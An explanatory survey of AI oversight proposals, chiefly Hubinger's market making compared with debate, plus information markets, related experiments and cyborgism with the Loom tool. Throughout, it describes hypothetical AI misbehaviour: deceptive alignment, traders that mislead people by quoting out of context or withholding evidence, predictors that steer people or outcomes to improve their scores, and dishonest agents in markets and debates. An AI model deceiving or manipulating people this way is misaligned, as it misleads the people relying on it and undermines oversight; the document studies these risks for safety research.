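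Under the trader's loss in market making, the trader gains nothing just by dividing an argument into pieces, because four movements of 0.10 in the same direction earn the same as one movement of 0.40. It gains from planning ahead when it can make the prediction swing back and forth. Suppose the prediction for the bridge is 0.50 and the trader has a reassuring engineering report. If it presents the whole report at once, the prediction rises to 0.80 and the trader earns 0.30, with nothing left to add. If it first quotes one worrying sentence out of context, the prediction falls to 0.30 and the trader earns 0.20. It can then supply the rest of the report, which raises the prediction to 0.80 and earns another 0.50, for a total of 0.70.

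A myopic trader presents the whole report at once, because it would get 0.30 for that and only 0.20 for the misleading sentence. A trader that plans ahead presents the misleading sentence first. If it has enough material, it can keep the predictions moving back and forth until the rounds run out, and the person may then have to decide before they settle.

Hubinger regards market making's need for per-step myopia as an advantage. He thinks nearly every method of training advanced AI needs some form of myopia to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it and it can pursue other aims later. Debate needs per-episode myopia, which means a debater has to plan its later turns but must not care about what happens after the debate ends. A model that already plans several steps ahead might also be planning beyond the end of the debate,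 and this would be hard to detect. With per-step myopia, an inspector would only have to find out whether the model plans across steps at all, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because writing a persuasive argument also takes planning. The opening sentences have to prepare for the conclusion, so an inspector would need to distinguish planning within one argument from planning across several. Rewarding the trader for one step at a time also does not guarantee myopia. Hubinger acknowledged in the discussion of the proposal that a suitable training algorithm can remove any incentive to look ahead, but the model may still learn to do so.

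### Open-ended questions

A model that answers only yes or no is of limited use, especially since it will sometimes be wrong and can't explain itself. In the extended version, the market maker therefore predicts whatever the person might write as a final answer, with a probability distribution over all possible texts. If asked how the town should repair its bridge, it might assign some probability to answers that recommend new foundations and some to answers that recommend a weight limit, each including the reasons a person would give.

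The market maker now has a low loss if it gave a high probability to the answer the person wrote. The trader has a low loss if its argument makes the market maker's old distribution a poor prediction of its new one. After training, users sample answers from the market maker's distribution. These should resemble what the person would have written after hearing every argument that might have changed their mind, not just the arguments for the two leading options.

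### Catching the trader's lies

Nothing in the setup described so far stops the trader from inventing evidence. To address this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate, but the trader questions saved copies of itself instead of an opponent. It can also inspect the copies' internal workings.

Suppose the trader falsely claims that divers examined the foundations. At the next step, it can ask the saved copy when the divers went down and what they reported. If the answers contradict each other, the trader can earn a reward by pointing this out and moving the prediction back. A myopic trader has no reason to protect its earlier lie, because the reward for that step is already fixed. Over time, the market maker should learn that such claims are later exposed and stop changing its prediction in response, so lying will no longer earn the trader a reward.

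Cross-examination works only on lies that the trader can expose. It also makes myopia more important, because a trader that planned ahead could tell a lie to collect a second reward for exposing it.

### Checking that both models are myopic

Cross-examination doesn't help if the market maker is deceptive, and the market maker is the model that people will rely on. It only makes predictions, but these affect which argument the trader chooses next, and the trader may quote them to the person. The predictions can therefore influence the person's belief, which the developers later use to score them.

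The market maker can lower its loss by using that influence. In the bridge example, the person ended up at 0.56, so the lowest possible loss was about 0.69. If the person had ended up at 0.99, it would have been about 0.06. A market maker that planned ahead would therefore do better if people became certain, whether or not they were right.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the same incentive with a medical example. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any prediction above 70% is far too high, because it triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%. A prediction of exactly 70% scores best, because the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%, fairly close to the prediction. A model trained to maximize its score would therefore cause the most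 deaths.

Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors by how much better each one does than the others. If one of them makes the outcome easier to predict, the others' predictions improve equally, so its score doesn't rise. Hudson's proof covers a decision maker who uses the predictions to choose an action, and it assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. The result doesn't carry over directly to market making, but it suggests that a second market maker might reduce the incentive to influence people.

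Hubinger's remedy is to have a person, helped by the market maker, examine each model during training and judge whether it is still optimising only for the current step. This judgement becomes an extra term in the model's loss, so the model is penalised for signs of planning ahead. The market maker would need practice on questions about oversight to be useful for this. Hubinger hopes its help will improve as it gets better at predicting what people would conclude after careful thought.

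The check is partly circular, because the market maker helps to inspect itself, and its help would be worthless if it were already deceptive. Planning therefore has to be detected as soon as it begins to develop and removed before it can turn into deception. That requires tools that show how a model reaches its outputs, and Hubinger says it is still quite unknown whether combining such tools with market making would work.

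More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has argued for safety based on the training process instead of on inspection. It considers harms so specific that a predictor would be very unlikely to cause them by chance. Only a tiny share of the predictors that fit the data about equally well would make the many coordinated errors needed to cause such a harm. Training is therefore unlikely to produce one of them, provided that it never directly rewards a predictor for the later consequences of its predictions. A comparable precaution in market making would be to treat the person's final belief as a fixed target in each update, so that the market maker gets no credit for influencing it.

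### Does a settled belief have to be true?

Even if both models were perfectly myopic, market making would aim only at the person's reflective equilibrium, and nothing in the procedure checks that belief against the facts. If a false argument convinces people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply, an ideal market maker will predict the false belief. Hubinger accepts that this could happen. He tentatively thinks that market making probably has a better equilibrium than debate, because the trader can bring up any position. The problem is most serious for questions of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe, because the answer doesn't depend on what people believe.

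The procedure also tests the belief less thoroughly than the term "reflective equilibrium" suggests. When the predictions settle, the trader can't find any single argument that would move them much, but two arguments together still might. Suppose the builders used an unusual type of weld, and such welds crack in hard frost. Neither fact alone would move the predictions much, so a myopic trader has no reason to mention one in preparation for the other. It can present both in one message, but some cases against a belief are too long for that. The restriction that stops the trader from misleading people in stages can also stop it from building a long, honest case.

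The order of the arguments can matter too. If the first strong argument affects how a person interprets everything afterwards, the same person might settle at 0.2 after one sequence and at 0.8 after another. The market maker would then learn to predict whichever belief the trader's usual sequence leads to.

A commenter called Ofer described an extreme case in which the trader's first argument convinces the person of the answer furthest from the prediction and also persuades them not to read anything else. No later argument can have any effect, so the predictions settle at once. The trader earns the largest possible reward, and from the outside the result looks just like a belief that has survived every objection. Another commenter imagined a message that made the person run out of the room.

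Someone replied that the person sees no arguments until the predictions have settled. The problem remains because the market maker may correctly predict what the person would believe after running out of the room. Developers could require the person to read every argument before answering, but the first argument might still convince them that all the later ones are lies. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

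### When the predictions never settle

Another objection is that there may be no stable prediction. Whenever the market maker learns to predict the person's final belief well, the trader has a reason to switch to arguments that make the prediction wrong. If the trader can always lead the person to a different answer, even when the current answer is true, the prediction would never settle, and the market maker would at best give the right answer some of the time.

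This could happen even with a small and common bias. Suppose a person always gives slightly too much weight to whatever they read last, so they end at 0.60 if the last argument is favourable and at 0.50 if it is unfavourable. If the market maker predicts 0.60, the trader finishes with an unfavourable argument, and if it predicts 0.50, the trader finishes with a favourable one. The safest prediction is 0.55, a belief the person never holds, and the trader can still move the person 0.05 away from it every time.

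Hubinger replied that a misleading argument doesn't matter in the long run if another argument can undo its effect. The market maker would learn to account for the correction, so the misleading argument would stop moving its predictions and the trader would stop using it. The critic answered that this works only if all the necessary corrections fit into the exchange. If every correction leaves room for another misleading argument, the result depends on when the exchange ends.

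They also disagreed about what counts as myopic. The critic suggested that a trader might sometimes withhold information to keep the market maker from learning to predict the answer perfectly, because a perfect market maker would leave the trader with nothing to earn. Hubinger wouldn't call such a trader myopic, since it considers how its own habits have shaped the market maker. He wants a trader that treats the market maker as given and chooses the best argument for that step. The critic then asked how anyone would train such a trader, and doubted that the training scheme would reliably reach the truth even with unlimited data. Neither had a proof or an experiment that could settle the matter.

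### Questions that need more reflection than any in training

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what would happen with questions that take far longer to think through than any in training. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have discussed this in the centuries since without settling it. For example, they still don't fully understand when it is rational to vote, or what keeps harmful ideas from spreading under free speech. A market maker asked such a question would have to predict where centuries of argument would lead.

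The result depends partly on when training exchanges end. If they always end after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker learns to predict what the person believes at that point. On a hard question, that belief may depend mostly on the person's temperament and what they already knew. Dai thought a fixed limit would do less harm if people stayed uncertain until they had thought a question through, but doubted that most people could.

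Hubinger prefers to end an exchange only when the predictions have stopped changing. But developers can't wait indefinitely, so they would have to discard questions that take too long. The market maker would then train only on questions that people can settle fairly quickly, and the developers would have to hope it had learned the right general rule.

Training can't show which rule a market maker has learned. Suppose that on every training question, the person's belief stops changing within 10 rounds. One market maker predicts what the person will believe when no argument can change their mind, and another predicts what they will believe after 20 rounds. The two make identical predictions throughout training, because the person's belief at round 20 is already final. On a question that takes 500 rounds to settle, they may give opposite answers, and users couldn't tell which kind of model they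 had.

Hubinger said he couldn't predict what a real network would do in this situation. He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. Even if the model wasn't deceptive, he expected it to pursue some imperfect substitute for the intended goal. He presented market making as a good target to train towards, not as a way to make a model generalise correctly.

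Dai was most concerned about urgent decisions with permanent consequences, such as whether to join a new system of government run by AI. Hubinger answered that people should put off such decisions for as long as possible, and that more capable systems might give better advice by then. He conceded that waiting might not be possible. For this kind of question, market making offers a prediction about a process of reflection that nobody has completed, so nobody can check the prediction.

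### Information markets that check themselves

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) approaches the same problem through the economics of buying information. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, gets around this by having an AI agent inspect the offers and pass on to the buyer only those it judges worth the price.

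The agent can still make a bad choice if it lacks the context to judge an offer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let it consult the market about its purchase, and let the agent that handles that second purchase do the same, down to a fixed depth. The original decision must be able to draw on what the agents learn at the deeper levels. In their example, someone can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. The first offers of information reveal that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. A deeper one reveals that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who remembers this will boil the legumes, but one who uses it only to choose which of the first two offers to buy, and then forgets it, is left with rice as the best choice.

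They prove that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what the offers will contain would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that charges for information in the same way. But the protocol suits information that already exists and is easy to look up. Training a model to produce new information requires a different mechanism, which they present as a generalisation of market making.

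### Rewards computed after all the information is in

The new mechanism uses many copies of the same model. The first copy offers information to help a person make a decision, the second can add something that changes either the decision or the person's view of the first copy's contribution, and so on. The process ends when the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding anything. The developers record what the person would have decided after each contribution. At the end, the person uses everything they have learned to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. A copy's reward is

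R_n = E[U(a_n) − U(a_{n−1}) | all the information] − c_n,

where a_n is what the person would have decided after contribution n, U is how good a decision turns out to be, and c_n is the cost of the contribution. E stands for the person's final estimate.

An example shows why the timing of payment matters. A person thinks an event has a 10% chance. One true but misleading fact raises their estimate to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. Suppose both facts cost nothing and the person wants to state an accurate probability, as measured by the logarithmic score. If they pay as soon as they hear the information, the first fact alone seems worth 0.31, while both together seem worth only 0.04. A seller who knows both will therefore withhold the second.

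Now suppose the person computes the rewards at the end, when they believe 20%. Moving from 10% to 40% made the estimate worse, so the first contribution earns −0.05. The correction to 20% earns 0.09. The first copy would have earned 0.04 if it had given both facts itself.

This also removes the reward for swinging a belief back and forth. If one model received all the payments on a question, the intermediate steps would cancel out, and its total would equal the improvement from the first decision to the last, minus the costs. Hubinger's version rewards every movement, even one that only undoes an earlier movement.

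The copies could still gain by cooperating to withhold the correction, since they would then share 0.31 instead of 0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore put no limit on the number of copies, so another can always join and earn a reward for the correction. This assumes the next copy will choose that reward over helping the others.

They then work out the equilibrium, in which each copy makes its best choice at every point, given that all later copies will do the same. Only the first copy contributes anything. It must choose a contribution that later copies can't profitably add to, because they would lose more from the replies than they gained. Among all such contributions, it chooses the one that seems most valuable to a person who has read nothing else. The person would thus need to read only one statement, because the threat of replies would already have influenced the first copy's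 choice, much as a market maker, once trained, can be used without a trader.

However, a statement can survive every profitable reply without being the best one the model could have made. The equilibrium also assumes that the person draws exactly the right conclusions from whatever they read, taking into account that the model may be lying. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a persuasive argument may lead people to settle on something false.

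A counterexample in the paper shows that the mechanism can suppress the truth even with such an ideal person. To apply it to the bridge, suppose the town has to choose between keeping the bridge closed and opening it, and the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Before anyone offers information, keeping it closed seems best. A calculation shows that the bridge is strong enough to open, but an old report suggests that the steel is weaker than the calculation assumes. Each costs almost nothing to present. A laboratory test would show that the calculation is right and the report wrong, but it costs 100.

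The first copy has determined that the calculation is correct. But if it presents the calculation, the second copy can earn a reward by citing the old report. No copy will give up 100 for the test to earn a reward of 1. The first copy would therefore lose, so it presents nothing and the bridge stays closed. The town would have made the right choice if it had heard only the calculation.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show, but have not proved, that the damage is limited, with the chosen information falling short of the best available by at most the cost of defending the best. In the bridge example, this limit would be 100, far more than the decision is worth, so the guarantee would be useful only for truths that cost little to defend.

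## Debate and market making compared

A commenter on *AI safety via market making* used a simple task to compare the proposal with debate. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time has to learn the sum of a long list. The models can see and add the whole list, so the comparison depends only on how well each method conveys what they know to a judge with very limited abilities.

### Adding a long list

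Suppose Alice falsely claims in a debate that the eight numbers 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6 add up to 70, when the total is 64.

1. Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 33 and the last four to 37. The judge confirms that 33 + 37 = 70. Bob challenges the 37.
2. Alice says that 14 and 3 make 17, and that 8 and 6 make 20. The judge confirms that 17 + 20 = 37. Bob challenges the 20.
3. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and rules against Alice.

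The judge has done three additions. Each round halves the part of the list in dispute, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and a list of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. The judge never checked that the first four numbers add up to 33, but Bob would have challenged that figure if it had been wrong.

In plain market making, each of the trader's arguments can give the sum of two numbers, which the person can check. The trader could say that the last four numbers add up to 31, but the person has no reason to believe it. If the trader later says 37, the person can't tell which is right without doing the additions. Adding eight numbers therefore takes seven arguments, and adding a million takes 999,999.

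The commenter compared the two using complexity classes. He placed plain market making in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because the person must be able to verify the whole case from the arguments presented. Debate reaches PSPACE under ideal play, since the judge only has to decide which side is right about one small part of a huge argument. Market making would therefore answer fewer questions than debate for the same amount of reading. Developers could allow longer exchanges, but people would then have to read more during training.

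### Quoting the market maker's predictions

Hubinger called this a very good point and proposed letting the trader quote the market maker's predictions on other questions. The judge then accepts only two kinds of argument. The first is that the sum of a single number is that number. The second is that a list has a certain sum because the market maker's predictions for the sums of its two halves add up to that total.

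Suppose the market maker predicts 70 for the sum of the eight numbers. The trader responds that the market maker also predicts 33 for the first four and 31 for the last four, which add up to 64. The judge checks that one addition and accepts 64, and training then corrects the market maker's poor prediction.

This works only if 33 and 31 are right, and Hubinger showed by induction that they will be. If the market maker gets a single number wrong, the trader can correct it with the first kind of argument. Once all the single numbers are right, the trader can correct any wrong sum of two numbers, then of four, then of eight. When the trader can no longer change any prediction, all of them must be correct. The judge only has to do one addition per question, however long the list is.

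The other additions now happen during training on shorter lists. Repeatedly halving a list of eight numbers produces 15 questions: eight about single numbers, four about pairs, two about groups of four and one about the whole list. The method saves human effort only if the market maker learns a general rule from some of these questions and applies it to lists that nobody has checked.

### Circular support

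The critic objected that the judge now has to trust predictions without being able to verify them. Early in training, many of them will be wrong. The trader can quote a wrong prediction, the judge will accept what follows from it, and the market maker will learn from the mistake as if it were correct. Another commenter added that longer lists depend on more predictions, so an error is more likely, and the correct answer may not get the lower loss.

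Two wrong predictions can also support each other. Suppose the market maker predicts that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The trader can defend each prediction by citing the other, and both steps are valid algebra. The error is obvious with numbers this small, but the critic asked readers to imagine equations so long that a person could check each rearrangement without being able to check the result.

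Adding up a list avoids circular reasoning because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers. Hubinger thought a judge could, at least in theory, insist on such an order for anything a computer can work out. The critic answered that real people wouldn't manage it, and compared the idea to assuming people could write down a reward that captures everything they want. It is often unclear which of two questions is simpler. For example, a town may trust a report on its bridge because the engineer is competent, and think the engineer competent because the report seems sound.

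Circles may do less harm than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a true claim usually has many independent arguments in its favour, and the critic accepted that these are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Second, another participant expected people to find an argument from simpler cases more convincing than a roundabout one. If the market maker gives 143 as the sum of all but the last number, and the last number is 12, then 155 is easy to accept. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones. The participant admitted that this is less natural when a question has no obvious simpler cases.

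Debate handles short circular arguments better than market making does. The transcript shows the whole line of argument from the original claim to the disputed detail, so an opponent can point out that it has returned to its starting point. A circle longer than the debate is harder to expose. One suggestion was to make debaters give up some of their score each time they expand a claim. A debater with a circular argument would keep losing points without ever reaching something the judge can check, while an honest debater would lose points only a few times before winning. The judge should trust neither answer if neither side can support its own.

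### What each method could reach in theory

Hubinger extended the argument about lists to computation in general and compared several oversight methods by the hardest problems they could solve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives his updated results. In the table below, the first row is the critic's assessment and the others are Hubinger's. Each class contains all the ones above it.

| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
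|---|---|---|
| Market making, plain | NP | A proposed solution is quick to check |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with a feasible amount of memory |
| Market making with quoted predictions | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A proposed solution can be checked in exponential time |
| Market making with quoted predictions and pointers | R | A computer can settle them in some finite time |

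A computation with a trillion steps shows how market making reaches EXP. The judge asks the market maker for the computer's state at a particular step. The trader can correct a wrong answer by quoting the market maker's predictions for the step before, and the judge only has to check that the later state follows from the earlier one. The questions stay short because the step numbers have at most 13 digits. The method stops working when a step's number is too long for the judge to read. Pointers remove that limit by letting the judge refer to a text of any length and read only small parts of it.

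Which method is stronger in this table depends on what else the judge may use. Market making is stronger than plain debate only when the trader can quote predictions, and adding cross-examination puts debate ahead again. Pointers also help debate, because two competing debaters who can point into a table of unlimited size can convince a limited judge of anything a computer can work out.

Like the PSPACE result for debate, these results replace the person with a reliable polynomial-time algorithm and assume the models have unlimited ability. Hubinger also lets the algorithm consult the models during training, and assumes they reach the lowest possible loss. A method then counts as reaching a complexity class if some strategy for the judge makes every such model answer correctly. In the list example, the judge had to ignore all but two kinds of argument. A real person would have to discover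 a suitable strategy for each kind of question and stick to it.

People may find it hard to give a misleading argument no weight. One critic imagined a trader who claims to have picked two numbers at random from a list of 100, got 20 and 30, and concluded that the total must be about 2,500. The trader actually chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. If the judge gives this argument any weight, the trader has a reason to use it. Hubinger expected the trader to have an equally strong reason to expose the trick afterwards.

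No physical machine could solve every problem in these larger classes, so real models won't reach the optimum that the proofs describe. Hubinger accepted that safety arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models, and concluded that researchers also need guarantees for models that fall short of it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern about debate. The PSPACE result describes which answers a judge could certify, but developers also need to know whether training would teach a model to give those answers. The paper argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

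### Counting coins

The critic used another example to question whether training by market making would lead to the truth at all. A large number of coins are flipped, and a person has to say how many landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but the person sees only those the trader reveals, one per argument. The person counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads.

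Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins are heads, and the exchange allows ten arguments. The person first estimates 500 heads. Revealing a head raises the estimate to 500.5, and revealing a tail lowers it to 499.5. If the trader picks coins at random, the person's final estimate will be between 495 and 505, and the market maker's best first prediction is 500.2. Each coin then moves the prediction by about 0.5, so the trader earns a reward every time. The rewards give neither model an incentive to convey that the answer is 520, although both have that information.

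The randomness lets the trader keep earning rewards. If the trader always revealed heads, the market maker would learn to predict 505 from the start, and revealing another head would not change its prediction.

Debaters could settle the exact count in about ten rounds by repeatedly halving the coins, as with the list. A person in market making could do something similar by accepting only arguments that quote the market maker's predictions for each half. The critic agreed that such a strategy exists but didn't think people would find one for every question they might want to ask.

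The critic thought the problem would remain even when there is room to reveal every coin. If the trader always showed them all, the market maker would predict 520 from the beginning and the trader would earn nothing. The critic pointed out that a trader who reveals a coin only some of the time, and otherwise says nothing, remains unpredictable and earns a reward on average at every step. He therefore thought that even a trader who cares only about the current step would prefer to withhold some coins.

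Hubinger replied with the stricter definition of myopia described earlier, in which the trader treats the market maker's prediction as fixed. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects and ignores what the choice reveals about the chooser. He thought a trader that also considers how its habits affect predictions could still become deceptive.

That definition doesn't clearly solve the problem. Suppose one coin, a head, is still hidden and the trader can make one more argument. The person will answer 520 if the trader reveals the coin and 519.5 if the trader says nothing. If the market maker expects to see the coin and predicts 520, the trader earns 0.5 by staying silent and nothing by revealing it. If the market maker expects silence and predicts 519.5, the trader earns 0.5 by revealing the coin. Even with the prediction fixed, the trader's best move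 is whatever the market maker doesn't expect. The same choice arises with each earlier coin, so the small errors can add up.

The critic thought it possible to prove that self-play in debate reaches an equilibrium, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Market making is harder to analyse because the trader's arguments affect what it reads next, but its training is not supposed to take that effect into account. The procedure is therefore neither an ordinary two-player game nor a standard planning problem.

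### The first implementations

Hubinger wrote in 2020 that experiments would be very valuable, particularly to test whether training makes a model better than an ordinary language model at predicting what people will think after hearing the relevant arguments. The few implementations since have tested other things.

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a toy version of market making as a course project. It showed that openly available language models of the time could play both roles, but it did not include the reinforcement learning or any updates to the models. Holmes says the work falls short of evaluating how effective the proposal is.

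Gho and colleagues ran the loop on a much larger scale, with 16 models and five sets of questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge. The other three sets cover moral judgements, with real dilemmas from Scruples and questions about common-sense morality and justice from ETHICS. In each run, copies of one model played both roles. The market maker gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. The trader then wrote a one-sentence argument to move that probability as far as possible, under instructions not to make anything up. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

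| Family of models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The published average for GPT on justice is −1.0, but the five results behind it average −0.3.

Results varied widely around these averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on justice and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each did worse on four of the five sets. The largest loss was 3.5 points, for Llama 8B on common-sense morality. The researchers report no margins of error, so some smaller changes may be noise. Gho and colleagues think medium-sized models benefit most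 because they can follow the arguments but still have mistakes to correct. But the largest Qwen model gained 13 points on Scruples, more than any other model.

They also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but this is only the best case, and they don't give the debate results behind it. In their conclusion, they add that debate produced larger improvements than market making in some configurations. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

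The experiment differs from the original proposal in two basic ways. The market maker reported its own opinion, so nobody tested whether it could predict what a person would believe. The researchers also trained neither model, so the trader was following an instruction rather than responding to a reward, and the market maker could not learn which arguments to expect.

The trader was free to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones, yet the market maker became more accurate on average. This supports the proposal's assumption that true arguments usually influence a model more than false ones, at least on these questions. But the experiment had no condition in which the market maker reconsidered its answer without a trader, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments. The researchers also acknowledge that they assumed both models were acting in good faith.

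Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's paper also includes a working server where people can post a decision and AI sellers can offer information to help with it. The server implements their market for existing information, not their generalisation of market making for training models, and they report no test of whether the server improves decisions.

### Markets with ten traders

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement closer to a real prediction market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on questions from TruthfulQA, each with one right and one wrong answer. Each copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bet only if its confidence was higher than the price. A formula set the prices, so no model acted as market maker. The traders didn't exchange arguments. Each began with $100 and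 kept its winnings for the next question.

Such markets work best when participants make different mistakes. Here the correlation between two honest agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Begin and colleagues converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. Markets of 5 to 40 honest agents were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

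Much of the similarity came from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the answers raters preferred. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Between models from different families it was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

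Begin and colleagues then told some of the agents to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a form of debate in which ten agents gave their answers and reasons, read one another's, and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2 | 67.3 |
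| 2 | 8 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6 | 44.0 |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, and worse when most were dishonest. The margins of error overlap in every row except the last, so the clearest result is that one honest agent could do little in a debate against nine dishonest ones. Begin and colleagues think misleading arguments spread faster than the honest agents could correct them.

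This is weak evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, which has two debaters with opposing rewards and a separate judge. Putting nine liars against one honest agent tests how groups resist bad members. The market's advantage may not carry over to oversight either. Agents that bet against the truth lose money and have less to bet on later questions, but only because the experimenters know the right answers. When nobody can check the answer, payments can only be based on what a person ends up believing.

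The correlated errors matter more for the original proposal. If the trader and the market maker are copies of the same model, they probably share many misconceptions. The trader may never raise the argument that would expose a false prediction, so the prediction will look settled. Debate between two copies of a model has the same weakness. Using different models or assigning different roles might help. When Begin and colleagues told their ten agents to act as a sceptic, a specialist and so on, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

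They also had a single model revise its own answers over three rounds, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. This makes it less likely that extra attempts alone explain the gains that Gho and colleagues found, though the two experiments used different prompts and mostly different models.

### The experiment still missing

Nobody appears to have trained a market maker and a trader together the way Hubinger proposed. The coin example would be an easy place to start, because a short program could replace the person. The critic considered writing one in 2020. Training on this example would show whether the predictions settle, how far from the truth they end up, and whether a trader rewarded one step at a time learns to withhold coins.

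A fuller test would run Hubinger's training procedure with people, on questions whose answers only the experimenters know. This would take many judgements, so an AI judge fine-tuned on human verdicts could replace people for most of the training, as an AI judge already has in debate training.

The researchers would then give the market maker new questions and record its predictions before it saw any arguments. New participants would read the arguments and report what they believed. If the predictions matched these beliefs better than an untrained model's did, the market maker would have learned to anticipate the effect of arguments. No experiment has yet tested whether it can. The researchers would also compare the predictions with the true answers, and with the results of debate training using the same base model and the same amount of human reading time.

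The questions should include some on which a false argument persuades people more than the true one. Even a perfect market maker would get those wrong, and the comparison would show whether debate does any better.

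## How cyborgism works

In cyborgism, a person learns to use a base model without training it further, whereas debate and market making train models on a person's verdicts. *Cyborgism*, by Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus, presents this as an alternative to building automated research assistants. They think a good assistant needs the same abilities that would make an AI dangerous, above all the ability to pursue a goal over a long period. Assistants therefore can't help much until they have those abilities, and by then there may be little time left before someone builds an agent that people can't control. Kees and janus propose that a person supply the direction and use the model for its range of knowledge, ideas and styles.

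### The same traits as weaknesses and strengths

They list four things that base models do badly, and argue that a person can turn each of them to use.

| What the model lacks | Why this makes it a poor assistant | How a person can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The text wanders instead of heading for a result | The model will follow any line of thought, and a small edit can redirect it |
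| Long-term coherence | It loses the thread, and one mistake makes others more likely | Replacing the text gives a completely fresh start |
| Grounding in reality | It knows nothing of the present situation beyond the text | It can write in many voices and reason from false premises |
| Robustness | Quality varies widely and small errors build up | The best of many attempts may be very good |

Mistakes lead to more mistakes because the model predicts text that fits what came before. If a worked exercise contains two wrong sums, a third is a plausible continuation. The person can delete the wrong sums and continue from the point before them, and the model will keep no trace of the error, whereas a human colleague can't easily forget a bad idea.

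High variance in a model's output helps anyone who can recognise a good result. If one continuation in ten contains a useful idea, someone who reads a single continuation has a 10% chance of finding one, while someone who reads twenty has an 88% chance. A researcher can throw away the continuations that aren't useful, but a company selling a chatbot has to worry about them.

The argument builds on the earlier essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022), which describes the base model as a simulator with no aims of its own. The same model can write a smuggler who plans a route carefully, and then write the guards who catch him. A better predictor also doesn't necessarily write cleverer characters. If the text so far is a mediocre essay, a better model will imitate its mediocrity more convincingly.

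This means that nothing in the model should resist when the person steering it changes direction, for example by ending a scene, reversing a character's aims or introducing an objection. janus points out that during this kind of training, the model's predictions never become part of the text it reads next, so training gives it no direct incentive to control that text.

### Branching text with Loom

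The main tool is Loom, an interface that janus built for exploring many continuations of the same text. It works as follows:

1. The person writes an opening.
2. The model generates several continuations.
3. The person reads them and abandons those that lose the thread.
4. The person picks one, perhaps edits a few words, and asks for new continuations from that point.
5. At any time, the person can return to an earlier point and try another branch.

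The result is a tree of texts, which Loom's *glossary / ontology* compares to a choose-your-own-adventure story. Each path from the opening to the end of a branch is one version of the text.

Choosing one of the model's continuations, or branches, changes the context for everything that follows. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees, 2023), an introduction to the method, calls this implicit conditioning. Suppose a doctor begins with "The most promising way to block the virus is" and the model generates four continuations. The first names an enzyme, the second becomes an advertisement, the third becomes a patient's diary, and the fourth argues that most proposed drugs will fail because the virus mutates too quickly. If the doctor picks the fourth, the model then continues a text whose author takes mutation seriously, although the doctor has written nothing about it.

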